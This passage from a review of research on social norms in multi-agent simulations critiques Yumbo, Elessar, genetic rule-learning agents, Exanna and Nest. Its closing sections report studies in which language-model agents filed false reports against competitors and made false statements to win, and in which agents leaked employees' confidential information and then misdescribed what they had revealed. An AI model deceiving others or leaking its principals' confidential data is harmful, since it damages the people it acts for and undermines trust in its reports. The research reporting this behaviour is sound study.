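Each option affects four values for each person: pleasure, privacy, recognition and security. Yumbo compares the options with VIKOR, an existing method for decisions with several criteria. For each person's values, it measures how far an option falls short of the best one available, as a fraction of the gap between best and worst, and multiplies the result by a weight. S is the sum of these losses, and R is the largest single loss. VIKOR then rescales both to run from 0 for the best option to 1 for the worst, and combines them:

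`Q = k × S + (1 − k) × R`

The option with the lowest Q normally wins. A year later, Ajmeri, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Elessar*, worked through a version of Frank's case with k = 0.5:

| Option | Total loss (S) | Largest loss (R) | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell everyone | 4.5 | 4.0 | 0.50 |
| Tell common friends | 6.0 | 4.0 | 1.00 |
| Tell only Grace | 5.0 | 2.0 | 0.17 |

Telling everyone has the smallest total loss, but 4.0 of the 4.5 falls on Harold's privacy, so the app tells only Grace.

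The authors want to improve the lot of the worst-off person, an aim they take from the philosopher John Rawls. But R is the largest loss on any one value, not the largest total loss to any one person. In their example, the method picks the option in which only Grace knows. Frank then loses 2 on pleasure, 2 on recognition and 1 on security. His total of 5 is the largest individual loss under any option, compared with the 4 that Harold loses when everyone knows.

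The simulation results are more encouraging. Both studies gave 580 agents the preferences of 58 surveyed students and compared VIKOR with three simpler rules: follow the user's preference, choose the most private option, or follow the majority. In societies with mixed attitudes to privacy, the worst individual payoff in an interaction averaged 0.767 with Yumbo and at most 0.579 with the other rules. The corresponding figures in the Elessar study were −0.568 and at most −1.138. The average payoff was also slightly higher with VIKOR than with any other rule.

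Elessar is essentially a revision of Yumbo, so it doesn't count as independent confirmation. It uses the same survey, decision method and baselines, but has a new example app, new payoffs and a different fairness measure.

It also repeats the criticism of Poros, citing a privacy-cautious society in which majority voting gave the highest average payoff but the least fairness. This example matches the 2019 results, where majority voting averaged 1.551 and Yumbo 1.535, but not the 2020 results, where Elessar had the highest average in that society and the most private option was the least fair. Neither study ran Poros agents, so the criticism is plausible but untested.

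### Rules that an agent can state

Agrawal and colleagues returned to the ringing phone in 2022. Each of their agents stores up to 30 if-then rules, such as "if the call is urgent, ring". The agents start with no rules at all, whereas Poros agents start with the authors' default norms. They learn through XCS, an algorithm that evolves rules according to how well they predict rewards:

1. When a call comes in, the agent collects every rule whose condition holds. If these don't cover enough responses, it makes up a new rule from some of the facts of the call and a random response.
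2. It adds up the rewards that the rules predict for each response, giving fitter rules more weight, and picks the response with the higher value. Occasionally it picks at random.
3. It sees how others react and updates the rules that supported its choice. Each rule's predicted reward p moves a tenth of the way towards the actual reward r: `p ← p + 0.1 × (r − p)`.
4. Once those rules have had enough use, it breeds new ones. It draws 30% of them at random, takes the fittest two as parents, mixes their conditions and randomly adds or removes a condition.

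A rule's fitness depends on how accurately it predicts rewards, not on how large they are. Once a rule's error exceeds a small threshold, doubling it divides the rule's accuracy score by 32. The algorithm also favours general rules. For example, "ring if the call is urgent" can absorb "ring if a friend calls urgently" if it predicts rewards with less error.

An agent explains its choice by citing the rules that supported it. Suppose Alice's phone rings during a meeting with an urgent call from her family. Her agent cites two rules, "ring for urgent calls" and "ring for family". Charlie's agent follows the urgency rule but not the family rule, so it weighs only urgency against "ignore calls in meetings", using its own estimates of each rule's value. If the urgency rule outweighs the meeting rule, Charlie doesn't scowl at Alice.

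As in Poros, the observer's agent works out what it would have done, but it now receives reasons and can accept some and disregard others.

### Better scores with much the same behaviour

Agrawal and colleagues compared agents that explain with otherwise similar agents that only learn from sanctions. They ran each simulation eight times for 10,000 steps. The mixed society was half pragmatic, a quarter selfish and a quarter considerate. Selfish agents counted only their own payoffs, and considerate agents counted only others'.

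| Society | Experience without explanations | Experience with explanations | Cohesion without | Cohesion with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic | 1.21 | 1.94 | 55.7% | 88.8% |
| Selfish | 1.10 | 1.55 | 49.2% | 68.5% |
| Considerate | 0.97 | 1.93 | 69.7% | 77.5% |
| Mixed | 1.12 | 1.76 | 57.6% | 77.7% |

Considerate agents did well this time, whereas considerate Poros agents scored below zero in 2018. This may be because a rule can combine conditions, such as a call being urgent and arriving at home, which a simple linear regression can't do. But the weights and payoffs also changed, so this is only a guess.

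The authors count a norm as having emerged when at least 90% of agents comply with it. In the pragmatic society with explanations, the only such norm they list is "always ring", with 91.2% compliance. Without explanations, six norms emerged: ring for urgent calls, for family, for friends, for colleagues, at home and in the emergency room.

The authors call these six norms more cautious, but the difference is small. Together, the norms cover every call except casual ones from strangers to people in libraries, meetings and parties. In both societies, the phone of someone in a library will ring when a friend calls to chat, and no norm on either list requires agents to keep a phone silent anywhere.

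Such a small difference in behaviour seems unlikely to have raised cohesion by 33 percentage points. The way neighbours judge calls and receive payoffs is a more likely cause. The change in neighbours' payoffs could by itself explain the 0.73 gap in social experience here, as it could the gap in the 2018 simulation.

The selfish society provides the best evidence for this. Agents there ignore other people's reactions, so both types learned the same two norms, with the same adoption rates: answer urgent calls (91.4%) and ignore casual calls from strangers (90.2%). Although both types handled calls in much the same way, explanations still raised experience and cohesion by changing how people judged that handling. Agrawal and colleagues attribute this to neighbours who are selfish too and accept the explanation because they would have done the same.

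The callee's payoffs for casual calls from strangers also changed, from 0.00 in 2018 to −1.50 for answering and from 0.25 to 1.50 for ignoring. This makes "always ring" a strange norm for a pragmatic society. The callee and caller together get −1.00 if the callee answers such a call and 1.00 if not, so a shared norm of ignoring these calls would have a higher total. Perhaps the norm emerged because neighbours who had come to expect an answer penalised silence, or because the algorithm favours general rules.

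In an appendix, the authors rerun the study with the 2018 payoffs and report that their results hold. They show only social experience for this rerun, so it's unclear whether the same norms emerged.

### How the genetic agents compare with Poros

Agrawal and colleagues left Poros out of their main experiments because its agents have no explicit norms. A second appendix compares the two in a pragmatic society after 3,000 steps:

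| Measure | Poros | Genetic agents with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Social experience | similar | similar |
| Cohesion | 74.25% | 73.77% |
| Time per decision | 0.4355 ms | 0.0079 ms |
| Privacy score | 0 | 0.197 |

Stating rules therefore did no better than revealing the whole context on the two measures that Poros was meant to improve. Its advantages are that a developer can read the rules and that the agents decide about 50 times faster. The time saved is less than half a millisecond, which no phone user would notice, but a Poros agent gets slower as its history grows, while a genetic agent's decision time stays constant.

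The privacy gain is modest. The score is the proportion of the context that an agent withholds, and the context has three parts: place, relationship and urgency. A score of 0.197 means an agent withholds about 0.6 of a part on average. It reveals most of the context because it cites every rule that supported its choice, including very specific ones. If an agent cited only the rule "always ring", it would reveal nothing about the call, but it would also give Charlie little reason to excuse the interruption.

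### Choosing which reasons to disclose

In *Value-Based Rationales Improve Social Experience*, Tzeng and colleagues let agents leave some reasons out of their explanations. In their example, Bella isn't wearing a mask at the office during a pandemic because the office is safe and masks aggravate her eczema. If her colleague Alice cares mainly about health, Bella can say that the office is safe and not mention her eczema.

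The method, Exanna, starts with the rules behind a decision and removes any private fact that relates to neither person's values. The authors tested it with 200 agents, half of whom valued health and half freedom:

| What agents share | Share of private facts withheld | Social experience | Explanations accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0 | 0.59 | 58% |
| The rules behind the decision | almost 0 | 0.62 | 58% |
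| Those rules, filtered by values | 0.25 | 0.70 | 60% |

Sharing rules instead of the full context barely protected privacy here, so the small privacy gain in the 2022 study may not carry over to other settings. The filter did help without making explanations less acceptable.

However, Exanna filters facts by their relevance to people's values rather than their sensitivity. If Alice and Charlie both value health, the illness of a relative who calls Alice might pass the filter because it concerns health. The simulated agents also know what kind of person they are dealing with, which real agents would have to find out, and they still lose nothing by disclosing information. Tzeng and colleagues leave the harm from lost privacy to future work, as the Poros paper did with selective disclosure six years earlier.

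### When the observer does the explaining

Another 2024 study, *Norm Enforcement with a Soft Touch* (Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh), looks at what people say to someone who breaks a norm, rather than what the norm breaker says to them. It presents its framework, Nest, as a complement to Poros and the genetic agents.

The simulation has 100 agents, 30 of them infected at the start, who move between home, a park, a café and a vaccination clinic. The norm is that infected agents stay out of public places. Healthy agents can respond to a violation in three ways:

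- A **sanction** forces the violator into quarantine.
- A **direct message** states the norm and the likely punishment. The agent that receives it treats it as half a sanction.
- A **hint**, such as coldness, leaves the violator to infer the disapproval. It counts as 30% of a sanction.

The authors compared five societies. To keep the amount of feedback equal, they set the total chance of a response at 38% in every society except the one without any. Penalty agents only sanction. The other three types sanction 20% of the time and use a softer response 18% of the time. These are the averages over 20 runs:

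| Society | Healthy | Dead | Vaccinated | Infected agents staying home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No communication | 46.3% | 41.0% | 82.4% | 61% |
| Penalty | 77.6% | 19.8% | 36.7% | 96% |
| Direct messages | 76.3% | 20.8% | 35.3% | 95% |
| Expressed emotions | 67.1% | 29.1% | 32.7% | 95% |
| Nest (hints) | 97.5% | 2.1% | 93.6% | 99% |

Nest did best on every measure, scoring 0.31 on goal satisfaction while the others scored at most 0.26. Direct messages did no better than punishment alone. This is surprising because human players in an experiment by Andrighetto and colleagues contributed more when they could both punish and state the norm.

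Hints may not fully explain the better results, because Nest agents also feel guilt or pleasure about their own behaviour and agents in the direct-message society don't. A society with direct messages and guilt would have been a fairer comparison. The large difference in deaths probably comes more from vaccination than from isolation, since infected agents mostly stayed home in every society with communication. The hints were about staying away from other people, and the authors don't explain in any detail why such hints would lead so many more agents to get vaccinated.

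Nest agents always communicate honestly, as Poros agents do. Tzeng and colleagues acknowledge that people may deceive each other or withhold information.

### Justified deviations as feedback

In all these simulations, norms change because individual agents learn. *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium* (Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues, 2026) adds an organisation that can rewrite the norms. Murukannaiah and Singh, who co-wrote Poros, are among its seven authors. The paper is a research agenda without experiments, and it cites Poros as earlier work on norm violation and sanctions.

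The authors use "equilibrium" to mean a state in which people can follow the norms without acting against their values. When norms and values conflict, the organisation can revise its norms or people can reconsider their values. A pattern of violations suggests that something is wrong with the norm, though a single violation may be noise. The authors also propose that people deliberately test norms through low-risk deviations that serve a value and come with a justification.

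In Alice's office, management could notice how often people answer urgent family calls in meetings, read their reasons and add an exception to the policy. A compliance rate alone would be a poor guide since, as the authors point out, people may comply with a norm because they agree with it or because they fear the sanction.

The authors list six open challenges, including how to represent norms and values so that they can be compared, and how much misalignment should trigger a revision. In Poros, Alice's coworkers hear her explanation once. An organisation that learns from explanations would have to collect them, so the reasons would also reach a wider audience.

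### Reception outside the group

Most of the direct follow-up to Poros has come from its authors and their collaborators. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020), from outside the group, cites it. No independent team appears to have rerun the 2018 simulation or published a detailed criticism of it. *Harnessing the power of LLMs for normative reasoning in MASs* (2024), a position paper on using large language models in societies of agents, still described generating norm-related explanations as underexplored. It suggested that language models would be well suited to explaining why an agent did one thing and not another.

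Recent research on norms among language-model agents has mostly used different approaches from Poros. In *NormGym* (2026), a newcomer joins a community with a hidden norm and has to infer it from what others do and which actions they publicly sanction. The newcomer's position is similar to that of the Sanctioning agents that Poros was compared with. The norms are deliberately arbitrary, so they have no underlying purpose from which a newcomer could work out a sensible exception.

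### Accusations without a reply

In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) studied language-model agents that could report each other for breaking rules. The agents competed in one of three settings: marketing on social media, offering chatbot services or fishing in a shared lake. Half of them were bad actors. The researchers had trained some of these on unrelated bad material, such as insecure code, and instructed others to win at all costs.

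Under the simplest system, any report removes the accused agent. In the marketing and chatbot settings, the models trained on bad material filed many false reports against competitors, although nobody had taught them to. The system removed good agents almost as fast as bad ones.

The most reliable remedy gives each agent a reputation as a reporter:

`reputation = (2 + v) / (3 + v + k × (1 + 2 + … + f))`

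Here v is the number of reports that a checker upheld, f is the number it rejected and k sets how harsh the penalty is. Every agent starts with a reputation of 0.67. With k = 3, an agent whose first report is false drops to 0.33, and a second false report lowers it to 0.17. Reports from agents with a poor reputation count for less and eventually don't trigger a check by themselves. This system came first or second in 11 of 12 combinations of setting and type of bad actor.

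A violator has no formal chance to give reasons. The reporter justifies the complaint, and another language model checks that justification against the accused agent's recent actions and the norms. This may be reasonable for a rule against deceptive advertising, because few circumstances would excuse breaking it. It would work badly for Alice's meeting, because a checker given only the silence norm and the fact that the phone rang would uphold Charlie's complaint.

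The study also casts doubt on the assumption in Poros that agents are honest, since some of these agents made false statements when it helped them compete. A reputation score could work for explanations too, so that an agent that falsely claimed urgency would lose credibility. But someone would have to check the claims, and checking whether a call was urgent could intrude on the caller's privacy.

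Honest agents can also cause trouble if they have to decide what to reveal. *Trilemma* (2026) examines how language-model agents choose between honesty, confidentiality and completing a task, and analyses the reasoning behind 38 cases in which agents acting for employees disclosed confidential information. The agents usually recognised the risk but then found reasons to dismiss it, in some cases deciding that disclosure would protect the employee. Pressure to give a reason could lead agents to disclose something they would otherwise have kept to themselves. One agent revealed that the problem was its employee's pairing with a particular colleague, and later told the employee that it had needed to "give a real reason without disclosing" the details.
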